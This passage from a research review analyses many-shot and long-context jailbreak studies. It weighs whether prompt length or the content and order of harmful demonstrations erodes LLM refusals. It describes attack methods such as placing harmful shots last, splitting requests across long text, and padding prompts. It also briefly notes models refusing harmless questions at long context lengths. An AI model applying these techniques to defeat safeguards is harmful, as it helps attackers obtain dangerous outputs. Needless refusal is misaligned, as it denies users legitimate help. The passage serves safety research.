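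GPT-4o did well in Kim and colleagues' own check, and it counted almost no successes in many conditions, so it wasn't flagging ordinary refusals. It may be less reliable on unusual replies, such as a mixture of English and mock Latin from a model that has just read 128,000 tokens of mock Latin, because neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes them well. It is most important for a person to read the answers behind the 95% for Lorem Ipsum prose on Llama-3.1-70B, because the length explanation relies heavily on that figure.

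With 50 requests, the large gaps in the tables are too large to be due to chance. The difference between 10% and 40% on Llama-3.1-8B is 5 successes against 20, and the difference between 10% and 87% on Qwen2.5-7B is larger still. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, and these include nearly every comparison at full length on Qwen2.5-72B and the two smaller Llama models. Because Kim and colleagues screened out requests that the models would answer anyway, the results don't cover borderline requests, where filler might have more effect.

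Temperature 0 can also turn a small change in probability into a complete change in outcome, because the output is deterministic. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of beginning to comply with each of the 50 requests. At temperature 0 it refuses all of them. If a little filler raises the chance to 55%, the success rate goes from 0% to 100%. This could account for some of the jagged peaks, and it could also hide real effects that stay below the halfway point. Sampling several answers to each request at a normal temperature would show a smoother and more informative curve.

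The five repeats add less information than they appear to. On Llama-3.2-3B, all five runs with 64 varied harmful shots gave exactly 12%, and the standard deviation was also zero at every other number of shots. That would be surprising if reordering the shots affected the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate varied by nearly two points between runs even with no shots to reorder. The error bars probably reflect small numerical differences between runs.

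The full-length prompts nearly fill the models' context windows. Llama-3.1-70B has a window of 131,072 tokens, and the varied harmful shots take up 128,272 of them, which leaves about 2,800 for the instruction, the request and the answer. The essays were slightly shorter, leaving 4,800 tokens, but this probably doesn't explain their poor results, because the single-topic shots about criminal activities left even more room and succeeded on every request.

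Not all models become less safe near the context limit. In *When Refusals Fail*, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, refused slightly less often with moderate amounts of random filler and then much more often as the prompt approached the maximum. Llama-3.1-70B's behavior in the last few thousand tokens of its window may be specific to that model, or to the software that Kim and colleagues used to run it. Tests at 80,000, 96,000 and 112,000 tokens would show whether its refusal rate falls gradually with length or only when the window is almost full.

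## Harmless and harmful demonstrations mixed in counted proportions

When Kim and colleagues swapped half of the harmful shots for harmless ones, the number of harmful shots fell while the number of harmless shots rose, so either change could have affected the success rate. Dai and Patel varied the two numbers separately on four models, with no jailbreak instruction at the start of the prompt, so they could add harmless shots to a fixed number of harmful ones. The added shots should strengthen the attack if context length is the cause of its success, and weaken it or have no effect if demonstration content is.

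### Three hypotheses about which shots matter

Call the number of harmful shots $N_h$ and the number of harmless shots $N_b$ (the *b* is for "benign", the word in the paper). The hypotheses differ in which of these numbers determines the probability that a model complies with the target request:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, only the sum $N_b + N_h$ matters. The shots teach the model that the assistant complies, and what the users asked for makes no difference.
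- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only $N_h$ matters. The model already answers ordinary questions, so seeing an assistant do so tells it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but not equally. Harmless shots can raise compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

If harmless and harmful demonstrations are equally long, prompts with the same total number of demonstrations have the same number of tokens whatever the mixture. The total-count hypothesis and a pure length explanation then make the same prediction, so evidence against the total count is also evidence against length as the only cause.

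Dai and Patel tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The harmful shots came from a pool of 1,492 exchanges built on a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless questions came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The same model, a version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed, wrote the answers to both. Dai and Patel entered the shots as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first.

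They sent each of the 1,404 target requests twice, with a new random draw of shots each time, giving 2,808 answers per condition. The sampling error on a compliance rate is therefore about one percentage point, compared with about seven in the tests that used 50 requests.

### Changing the share of harmful shots

Under the total-count hypothesis, a prompt with 32 shots should work equally well whether all of them are harmful or none are. Dai and Patel used totals of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 shots, and for each total they made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the shots harmful. They then ran a chi-squared test, which measures whether several rates differ by more than chance would produce:

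$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{n\,(p_i - \bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

Here $n$ is the 2,808 answers at each share, $p_i$ is the compliance rate at the $i$-th share, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the five rates. Because they ran the test at six totals for each model, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, which corresponds to a statistic of about 13.7. If the five compliance rates were 30%, 31%, 32%, 33% and 34%, the statistic would be 12.9, just below that threshold. The test can therefore detect a difference in compliance of about five points between the lowest and highest share.

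Llama, Gemma and OLMo passed the threshold at every total number of shots, including four, and their compliance generally rose with the harmful share. Llama's p-value was about $10^{-24}$ with four shots and $10^{-195}$ with 64. GPT-OSS also passed at most totals, but its compliance stayed low for every mixture.

The test shows that the mixture affects compliance but does not show why, because raising the harmful share at a fixed total both adds harmful shots and removes harmless ones. Compliance would rise whether the harmless shots had no effect or worked against the attack.

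### Adding harmless shots to a fixed number of harmful ones

To tell these apart, Dai and Patel kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful shots in the prompt and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted the results, about 42,000 answers per model, with a logistic regression:

$$\text{logit}\,P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The logit is the log-odds of compliance. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_2$, is zero if harmless shots have no effect, positive if they amplify the attack, and negative if they dilute it.

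For Llama, $\beta_2$ is −0.178. Going from 0 to 32 harmless shots raises $\log(N_b + 1)$ from 0 to 3.5, which lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0.62 and multiplies the odds by 0.54. If the harmful shots alone produced 50% compliance, adding 32 harmless shots would lower it to about 35%. The last two columns of the table give the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Compliance with no shots | $\beta_2$ | p-value | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
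|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | $10^{-122}$ | 0.54 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | $10^{-174}$ | 0.50 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 | 1.12 | 53% |

The results for Llama and Gemma are hard to reconcile with the length explanation. Each harmless shot made the prompt longer and left the harmful shots next to the target request, yet refusals became more common. The harmless shots diluted the harmful demonstrations, which has the opposite effect to diluting the request. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the model's picture of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant.

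OLMo's results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. The p-value for its $\beta_2$ implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, so 32 harmless shots would move a 50% compliance rate to somewhere between 48% and 50%. The data were sufficient to detect a sizeable effect, and none appeared. The sign of $\beta_2$ may depend on training, since an earlier OLMo checkpoint showed amplification.

Of the four models, only GPT-OSS shows an effect in the direction the length explanation predicts, and it is tiny. Adding 32 harmless shots would raise its compliance rate from 10.3% to about 11.4%. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model against prompts full of harmful shots but not against mixtures.

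The paper doesn't report $\beta_1$, the effect of the harmful shots, but its other figures allow a rough estimate for Llama. With 64 shots in total, Llama complied about 23% of the time when 16 were harmful, 41% when 32 were, and 51% when 48 were. If $\beta_2$ is −0.178, these rates imply a $\beta_1$ of about 1. Doubling the harmful shots would then roughly double the odds of compliance, and doubling the harmless ones would cut them by about 12%. A harmful shot is much stronger evidence than a harmless one, but a prompt can hold many harmless ones.

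The 23% that Llama reached with 16 harmful and 48 harmless shots is also lower than the 33.8% it reached with no shots. According to the regression, removing the 48 harmless shots would raise the rate to about 38%, so the 16 harmful shots alone probably had little effect on this model.

The regression assumes that harmless shots have the same effect on the log-odds whether there are 8 harmful shots or 32, and Dai and Patel did not test for an interaction. It also uses logarithms, which grow more slowly than any power of the number of shots, including the power that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their persona prompts. A bigger limitation is that no condition replaced the harmless shots with meaningless text. The coefficient for harmless shots combines the effects of their length and content, so length could still slightly increase compliance while content reduces it by more.

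### Harmless shots that resemble the harmful ones

Besides being harmless, general conversation differs from harmful requests in subject and style, and possibly in length, even though Dai and Patel cut every shot to at most 2,000 characters. They therefore repeated their test of the share of harmful shots with two other sources of harmless shots.

For the first source of harmless demonstrations, a larger OpenAI model rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure. A question about building a weapon, for example, might become one about building a PC. Dai and Patel cut these exchanges to 1,500 characters to bring them closer in length to the harmful ones. The second source was OR-Bench, a benchmark of questions that sound unsafe but aren't. It controls for subject because its questions are close to safety topics.

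Compliance on Llama, Gemma and OLMo rose with the harmful share in the same way with both sources. The contrast was usually sharper with the rewrites than with general conversation. At 32 shots, for example, Llama's p-value was $10^{-179}$ with general conversation and less than $10^{-300}$ with the rewrites. If style or length had caused the difference, matching them would have shrunk it. Dai and Patel conclude that the models respond to whether the request in a shot is really harmful, and that seems right for these three models.

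The evidence that models distinguish harmful from harmless shots is less convincing for GPT-OSS. When the harmless shots were rewrites, its compliance didn't vary significantly with the harmful share at any total. When they were OR-Bench questions, it varied significantly only at 64 and 128 shots. The paper's claim that all four models distinguish the two kinds of shot therefore holds for GPT-OSS only with some kinds of harmless shot. The model resists the attack so well that its compliance varies little.

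OLMo's result at 128 shots is odd. The p-value was about $10^{-158}$ with the rewrites but only about $10^{-9}$ with general conversation, which is much weaker evidence than at 64 shots. The number of answers was the same, so the five compliance rates must have been much closer together. Dai and Patel don't discuss this, but one possible reason is that 128 ordinary exchanges, the longest harmless prompts in the experiment, raised compliance by themselves.

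These controls apply to the share of harmful shots. The $\beta_2$ values come only from general conversation, so there is no equivalent check on whether the rewrites or the safety-related questions also dilute the attack when the number of harmful shots is fixed.

### The order of the shots

Dai and Patel also rearranged the same 32 harmful and 32 harmless shots into five orders, which keeps the prompt's content and length constant. The orders were harmful shots first, harmful shots last, harmful shots in the middle, alternating, and random.

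The attack worked best when the harmful shots came last, directly before the target request. Alternating and random orders were less effective, and placing the harmful shots first or in the middle worked worst. Putting the harmful shots last instead of first raised compliance by 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Compliance on GPT-OSS again barely changed, staying within one or two points across all five orders.

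Total token count can't explain a gap of 35 points between two prompts that contain the same text in a different order. The simple log-odds model can't either, because it adds up the shots' contributions, and the sum is the same in any order. To explain the gap, it would need to give more weight to recent shots. The results from Bigelow and colleagues can't test this, since every shot in their prompts pointed towards the same persona.

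The harmful shots did about equally badly at the start of the prompt, where 32 harmless shots separated them from the request, and in the middle, where only 16 did. Sixteen harmless shots were evidently enough to cancel most of the advantage of being last. This also suggests that the regression underestimates dilution, because Dai and Patel put the harmless shots at the front for that experiment, where they probably matter least.

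Placing the harmful shots last also worked best when there were few of them. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless shots, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when the harmful ones came last and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Its rate with no shots was 22%, so in the worst order the harmful shots had almost no effect. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless shots, alternating them worked slightly better (72.5%) than putting the harmful ones last (68.3%). That makes sense if the attack needs a few harmful shots close to the request, because both orders provide them.

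When only 16 of the 64 shots were harmful, placing them last still gave the highest compliance on Llama, about 23%, but the ranking of the other orders changed. Placing the harmful shots first gave 19.7%, slightly more than alternating them with harmless ones (16.7%) or using a random order (15.8%). All of these rates are below the 33.8% that Llama reached without any shots.

### Copying a format without complying

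A prompt full of compliant answers could teach a model both how the answers look and that the assistant gives them. To separate these, Dai and Patel started every demonstration answer with a fixed phrase, either a neutral one ("Answer:") or a cheerful offer to help. They counted how often the model's reply began with the same phrase and how often the model complied.

Llama copied the neutral phrase 86% to 92% of the time, whatever the share of harmful shots. Over the same range, its compliance rate went from 10.5 points below its no-shot rate to 17 points above. When the prompt had equal numbers of harmful and harmless shots, even Llama's refusals began with the neutral phrase 87% of the time and with the offer to help 52% of the time. Llama therefore refused even though it had learned from the shots.

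Gemma showed the opposite pattern, beginning with the offer to help in 52% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel infer that refusal overrides everything else Gemma has picked up from the prompt, whereas in Llama the format and the refusal are separate. OLMo resembled Llama but copied less often.

The phrase offering help also affected compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo and lowering it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disturb the way it normally starts a compliant answer.

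Kim and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B among their models, so Llama's agreeable refusals add to the doubts about their judge. If about half of Llama's refusals can start with an offer to help, a judge that gives too much weight to the opening will count some of them as successful attacks.

### Refusals as counter-evidence in prompts with images

Mixtures also matter on newer commercial models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* varied the mixture on all seven of its models, with up to 12 shots in a prompt. The comparison is looser because the paper mixed harmful shots with what it describes as examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals, rather than with ordinary questions and helpful answers. Here, "safe shots" refers to the former and "harmless shots" to the latter.

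The theory adds two steps to the log-odds model. The first links the model's hidden mode to what a judge observes:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,P(\text{harmful mode} \mid \text{shots})$$

where $p_s$ and $p_h$ are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and the harmful mode. If $p_s$ were 10% and $p_h$ were 70%, then even a model that was certainly in the harmful mode would give harmful answers only 70% of the time. Attack success can therefore level off well below 100%.

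The second step covers mixtures. If a harmful shot adds $\alpha$ to the log-odds and a safe shot subtracts $\beta$, then after $k$ shots, of which a share $r$ are harmful,

$$\ell_k = \ell_0 + k\,[\,r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\,]$$

The bracket is zero when $r = \beta/(\alpha + \beta)$. Lengthening the prompt without changing the mixture strengthens the attack when $r$ is above that share and weakens it when $r$ is below.

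These are the success rates for the text version of the attack on three of the models:

| Shots in the prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 19% |
| 2 harmful, 6 safe | 26% | 12% | 17% |
| 4 harmful | 44% | 29% | 38% |
| 4 harmful, 4 safe | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| 6 harmful, 2 safe | 50% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 harmful | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| 12 harmful | 62% | 47% | 51% |

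The rates with no shots are high because the target requests contained small changes designed to get past the models' defences. Success rose with both the number and the share of harmful shots. With eight shots in total, increasing the harmful ones from two to eight roughly doubled the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B and tripled it on GPT-5.4.

Two rows of the table come close to testing the effect of adding harmless shots. Both have four harmful shots, and one also has four safe ones, which make the prompt longer. The longer prompt did worse in all 21 comparisons (seven models, each with image, text and combined versions of the attack), by between 0.6 and 10.9 points. Length explains none of these drops, though examples of refusal can be expected to encourage refusal. Wei and colleagues had found the same effect when they put one refusal before ten harmful exchanges.

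The equation can also predict one row from the others. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rows with no shots and with four harmful shots give an $\alpha$ of about 0.26, and adding four safe shots gives a $\beta$ of about 0.05. For two harmful and six safe shots, these values predict 25% success, and the observed rate was 26%. The same calculation predicts 19% for Gemini, against 17% observed, and 18% for GPT-5.4, against 12%. These predictions are reasonably close for a model with two constants, but a constant $\alpha$ fails with larger numbers of shots. On Qwen3-VL-8B, each of the first four harmful shots added about 0.26 to the log-odds, and each of the next eight added about 0.09.

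As a more formal check, the paper fitted a logistic formula to some of the measurements, using the number and share of harmful shots, the number of harm categories they covered and the strength of the changes to the inputs. The formula predicted the remaining success rates with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. It has no term for the number of tokens, but the experiments never varied that number separately, so the good fit doesn't rule out a role for length.

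Varying the number of harm categories is useful because it changes the content of the shots while their number stays at eight. In the text version, success on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when all eight shots came from one category to 42% when they came from eight. This agrees with Anil and colleagues, who found that varied shots worked better than shots on a single topic.

Another experiment spread the same shots over several turns. With eight harmful shots, success on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by four to six points, but success still rose with the number of shots. The paper concludes that only the accumulated evidence matters, not its placement. That conclusion is too broad, because the experiment changed how the shots were divided into turns but not how far the harmful shots were from the request. When Dai and Patel changed that distance, compliance changed by up to 35 points.

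The reported error bars also have a problem. In the image version, the seven standard deviations for prompts with two harmful and six safe shots match those for prompts with no shots to two decimal places. Separate experiments would almost never produce that, and several other rows share most of their values. At the least, somebody seems to have copied the wrong figures into a table, so the small differences between conditions are not very reliable. The large differences appear on every model and would remain even with quite big errors.

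### Why harmless shots raised success in other experiments

The results on Llama-3.1-8B seem to contradict each other. Dai and Patel found that harmless shots made the model refuse more, while Kim and colleagues found that eight harmless shots raised attack success from 2% to 22%.

Dai and Patel's shorter prompts explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Their shots had at most 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, so their longest prompts, with 128 shots, had at most about 64,000 tokens. The sudden jump on Llama-3.1-70B happened between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so they could not have seen a similar one. But length doesn't explain the conflict on the smaller Llama, where the harmless shots worked best at about 2,000 tokens, well within the range both teams tested.

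The scoring also differs, but this should matter little because Kim and colleagues' attack success rate is close to a compliance rate. The choice of target requests probably matters more. Kim and colleagues had screened out requests that the models would answer anyway, so harmless shots could hardly lower the success rate. Dai and Patel kept all their requests, and Llama complied with a third of them with no shots in the prompt. Some of the dilution they measured may come from Llama starting to refuse borderline requests that it would normally answer.

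The jailbreak instruction is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Harmless exchanges may have reinforced the role-play instruction in Kim and colleagues' prompts. Dai and Patel's prompts had no such instruction, so the same kind of exchange showed only an ordinary assistant at work. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of examples in defensive prompts also depended on the instruction. A few examples made models up to 4.5% safer if the instruction described a safe assistant's role, but up to 21.2% less safe if it set safe answering as a task.

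Kim and colleagues' figures also contain signs of dilution. If their half-and-half prompts were evenly split at every size, a 16-shot mixed prompt contains 8 harmful shots and 8 harmless ones, so it can be compared with a prompt of 8 harmful shots alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harmless half lowered success in seven of the eight comparisons from 1 to 128 harmful shots. With 32 harmful shots, for example, success fell from 34% to 16%. The longer prompt also put more text between the instruction and the request, which may explain some of the drop. On Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, adding two harmless shots to two harmful ones raised success from 49% to 72%, so the effect of harmless shots depends on the model even with the same instruction.

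## Long harmless text around a single harmful request

The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to put one harmful request in a long stretch of ordinary text, with no demonstrations. Kim and colleagues came close to this with their essays, but a jailbreak instruction always preceded the essays. If length is the cause, a request without that instruction should succeed more often as the text grows, whatever the text is about and wherever the request appears.

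Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested this with 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. In their main condition, the request came first, followed by thousands of tokens of harmless prose. The prose covered a related subject but did not contain the answer. A classifier judged whether each reply carried out the request. They also ran a many-shot attack on the same benchmark. The table shows the attack success rates.

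| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Surrounding a single harmful request with long harmless text more than doubled attack success on Llama, with no demonstrations or jailbreak instruction. The gain on Gemini was about five requests out of 80, which could easily be chance, and Mistral showed no gain. Shah and colleagues conclude that context length is a primary driver of the loss of safety, which fits the results for two of their four models.

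The many-shot attack did worse than harmless text on every model except Gemini, where it did much better. On Mistral it also did far worse than the request alone, so the harmful shots seem to have made the model more cautious, as they did in Kim and colleagues' tests on the Llama models. The last two columns can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, though, because a many-shot prompt has the request at the end.

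### Refusing less and answering harmfully

Shah and colleagues measured compliance as well as success, counting a reply as compliant if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Compliance was higher than success throughout. On Mistral, compliance rose as the text grew, while success fell from 58% to 54.5%. They infer that the long text made Mistral worse at carrying out the request, even though it refused less often.

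The relation between the two measures is a simple product:

$$\text{success} = C \times A$$

where $C$ is the compliance rate and $A$ is the share of compliant replies that do what the request asked. To take invented numbers, if $C$ rises from 70% to 85% while $A$ falls from 83% to 64%, success drops from 58% to 54%. Longer text helps an attacker only while $C$ grows by a larger factor than $A$ shrinks. That happened on Llama and Qwen, so refusal can break down before comprehension does, as the length explanation has to assume. But it doesn't always happen.

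The padded agents in *When Refusals Fail* can be analysed in the same way. With 200,000 random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals cut the share of harmful tasks it attempted from about 95% to about 60%, a factor of 0.63. If its ability on harmful tasks halved, as its score on harmless ones did, the harmful score should have dropped to about 0.32 of its starting value, and the observed drop was threefold. Lost ability and extra refusals therefore each did a comparable amount of the work. (The split is approximate, because an agent that refuses partway through still earns credit for the steps it completed.)

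For Grok 4 Fast, whose refusals fell by at least half, $A$ went to zero. Filler made only one of the four agents, DeepSeek-V3.1, slightly more useful to an attacker. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmful tasks rose a little and its refusals dipped. Its score on harmless tasks was only 10 points lower at the longest padding than with none. GPT-5 refused so often at every length that its results are weak evidence of its ability.

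Agents can also refuse late, after they have run a search or called another tool. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with padding, especially for Grok. Such tasks count as safe in a refusal rate even though the agent has done part of them.

Refusal rates can also rise for reasons other than caution. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on harmless questions that contain a false premise. Claude Haiku declined to answer none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5's refusals reached 78.8% by 512,000. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals could have the same cause, and *When Refusals Fail* raises the possibility that something other than safety training triggers them. GPT-4.1-nano also refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its ability kept declining.

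### What the surrounding text is about

Shah and colleagues found that unrelated text had much less effect than related text on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that length alone is not enough. Their unrelated text was web-page code, though, so some of the gap may come from the contrast between code and prose rather than from the difference in subject.

They suggest that a model pays little attention to irrelevant text, so only relevant text draws attention away from the request. The attention model is consistent with this if related tokens score higher than unrelated ones. Suppose again that the request has 20 tokens, each scoring 5 above an unrelated token. Among 20,000 unrelated tokens, the request gets about 13% of the attention. If the other tokens are related to it and score 2 higher, its share falls to about 2%. Each related token counts as much as $e^2$, or 7.4, unrelated ones, so 20,000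 related tokens dilute the request as much as 148,000 unrelated tokens would. This change keeps the dilution mechanism but drops the claim that the number of tokens is what matters.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 tasks, each pairing web documents averaging about 5,400 words with an instruction that could lead to an unsafe answer. For 400 of the tasks, the researchers replaced the document with random words or a document about a different kind of harm, keeping the length constant. All four models in this test were least safe with the original, relevant document. The two replacements had similar effects.

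Relevance mattered a good deal for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but fairly little for the Llama-3.1 models, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Shah and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark's documents are also not strictly harmless filler, since many describe crimes or other sensitive subjects, and a model can give an unsafe answer just by restating them.

Lu and colleagues then varied document length in 200 tasks whose documents had more than 8,000 words, keeping the most relevant paragraphs at each length. The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew, which looks more like an effect of length, although the later paragraphs were also on the subject. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, so the content seems to be the cause for them.

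The benchmark's headline numbers overstate the drop in safety. Llama-3.1-8B was safe on 74.2% of instructions without a document and on 13.4% with one. But a task with a document counted as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, the rate would still fall to 55%. The scoring rule could therefore explain about 19 points of the 61-point drop.

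### Where the request appears

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the request within a 20,000-token prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, both compliance and success fell steadily as the request moved from start to end. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance was highest and success lowest with the request in the middle, presumably because the model failed both to detect the harm and to find and answer the question. Success on Qwen was highest with the request at the start. A browser agent built on GPT-4o also carried out harmful goals more often when they came at the beginning of its prompt than at the end.

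This limits what the experiment can establish about many-shot jailbreaking, because harmless text had the largest effect when it came after the request, and a many-shot prompt puts the request last. Shah and colleagues offer two reasons for the effect. Models may give more weight to nearby text, and refusals in safety training mostly come immediately after the request, so a request followed by 20,000 tokens of other text doesn't resemble that training. On this view, the distance between the request and the reply is what matters, and total length matters only because it allows that distance to grow.

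Models that use tools create this distance themselves, since the results of each tool call enter the context after the user's request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that included images, both with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures to refuse became more common as the number of tool calls rose.

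That last trend is weak evidence for dilution, because the number of calls depends on the model's own behavior. A model that is going to refuse may do so without zooming in on the picture first, so willingness to answer could lead to more calls, rather than more calls leading to an answer. A stronger test repeated the request and image just before the final answer. This lengthened the context, yet refusal failures fell by 7.6% on average, and every model improved. If length alone caused the failures, they would have risen slightly.

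Takehi and colleagues also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original image. The failure rate was 34% with either tool, and they conclude that the content of the tool's output is not the main cause. But the fake tool still put a relevant picture after the request, so this result doesn't show that irrelevant output would have the same effect.

Evidence from a more recent agent is limited. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on cybersecurity tasks, with the model either starting each phase of a task afresh or carrying over its earlier work. Correct refusals were 3.9 points lower with the longer context, and correct compliance did not change. The comparison used 50 tasks and a single run, so a difference this small could be noise.

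Putting more text between a request and the reply weakens a model's ability to do the task as well as its refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, the ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to carry out harmful tasks declined faster when the random filler came after the task description than when it came before. Shah and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since requests at the start succeeded more often. But their models had to write one answer after 20,000 tokens of readable prose, while the agents in *When Refusals Fail* had to follow detailed instructions over many steps after as many as 200,000 random tokens. In the earlier formula, moving the request away from the reply probably raises $C$ and lowers $A$ in both cases, with $A$ falling more for the harder task.

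### Whole and scattered requests in up to 64,000 tokens

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of unrelated text. The researchers placed 100 harmful requests from AdvBench at random points in old books and added a neutral question at the end that asked the model to use the inserted information. In the control condition, the request appeared whole. In the others, it was split into two to four pieces, none of which stated it completely, so the model had to infer the harmful aim. They tested 15 models with no added text and with contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

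A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the answer fully met the harmful aim, counted as a success. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over the three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Whole: none | Whole: 16,000 | Whole: 64,000 | Split: none | Split: 16,000 | Split: 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 0% | 4% | 5% | 44% | 57% | 58% |
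| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 45% | 73% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 9% | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 42% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 36% | 40% |

Most of the increase in attack success came from splitting the request, which raised the average from 0% to 44% with no added text. Adding 64,000 tokens of books raised it another 14 points, nearly all of them in the first 16,000 tokens. The effect of the books varied widely between models. Success against GPT-oss-120b rose from 9% to 60%, while Qwen3-Next-80B became safer.

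Going from no text to 16,000 tokens both lengthens the prompt and moves the pieces far apart. Fu and colleagues tested the two effects separately on GPT-oss-120b. The success rate rose from 8% at 1,000 tokens to 21% at 16,000 when the pieces were side by side, and from 23% to 42% when they were spread through the whole text. Both length and distance mattered on this model, but spreading the pieces out made almost no difference on the smaller GPT-oss-20b.

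The position of the pieces made little difference for GPT-oss-120b, probably because the neutral question always came last, so the text immediately before the reply was the same in every case. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the position of the request did matter.

When the same structures held a harmless aim, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash recovered it 95% to 100% of the time at every length, so inability to find the pieces doesn't explain the results. The control with whole requests is less conclusive. GPT-oss-20b answered a whole harmless request correctly 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens, so some of its apparent safety at that length may be a failure to find or follow the request.

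How much the model reasons before answering also changes the effect of length. With low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b's success rate on split requests rose from 28% with no added text to 88% at 64,000 tokens. With high effort, it rose from 8% to 37%. The model refused more often with high effort, even though reasoning adds tokens between the request and the reply. In a pilot test by Zhao and colleagues, longer reasoning was associated with more compliance instead. The model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% with its usual reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. The number of tokens a model has produced evidently doesn't determine whether it will refuse.

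Of these tests, the whole-request control is the closest to a many-shot prompt, where the harmful question is explicit. Adding 64,000 tokens of unrelated text raised success by at most 4 points on 11 of the 15 models and by 8 or 9 points on three more. Gemini 3 Flash, at 45%, accounts for over half of the average increase. So for most of these models, length alone has very little effect when the request is explicit and the added text is unrelated to it.

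Low starting rates may make the effect of length look smaller than it is. Shah and colleagues measured an increase from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 1.5 in log-odds. The same gain would raise a model that starts at 1% to only about 4%, close to the average that Fu and colleagues measured. Length could therefore have a modest effect on many models that still refuse almost every explicit request.

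These controls also don't test the nearly full context window at which Llama-3.1-70B's refusals collapsed in Kim and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues stopped at 64,000 tokens, and Shah and colleagues varied the request's position in prompts of only 20,000 tokens.

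## What changes inside the model as the context grows

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model by reading its activations and attention weights as the context grows. If length is the cause, the refusal signal that the target request triggers should fade. If the demonstrations are the cause, they should push the model's activations towards compliance. Researchers have found both effects, but never in the same prompts. The evidence that the signal fades comes from safety classifiers and from a model that reasons at length after reading the request, while the evidence of a push towards compliance comes from a many-shot experiment that did not control for length.

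### Share and length in safety classifiers

In the LongGuard tests, Chen and colleagues lengthened an input either by surrounding an unsafe passage with Wikipedia text or by repeating the passage. They ran 15 safety classifiers on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words.

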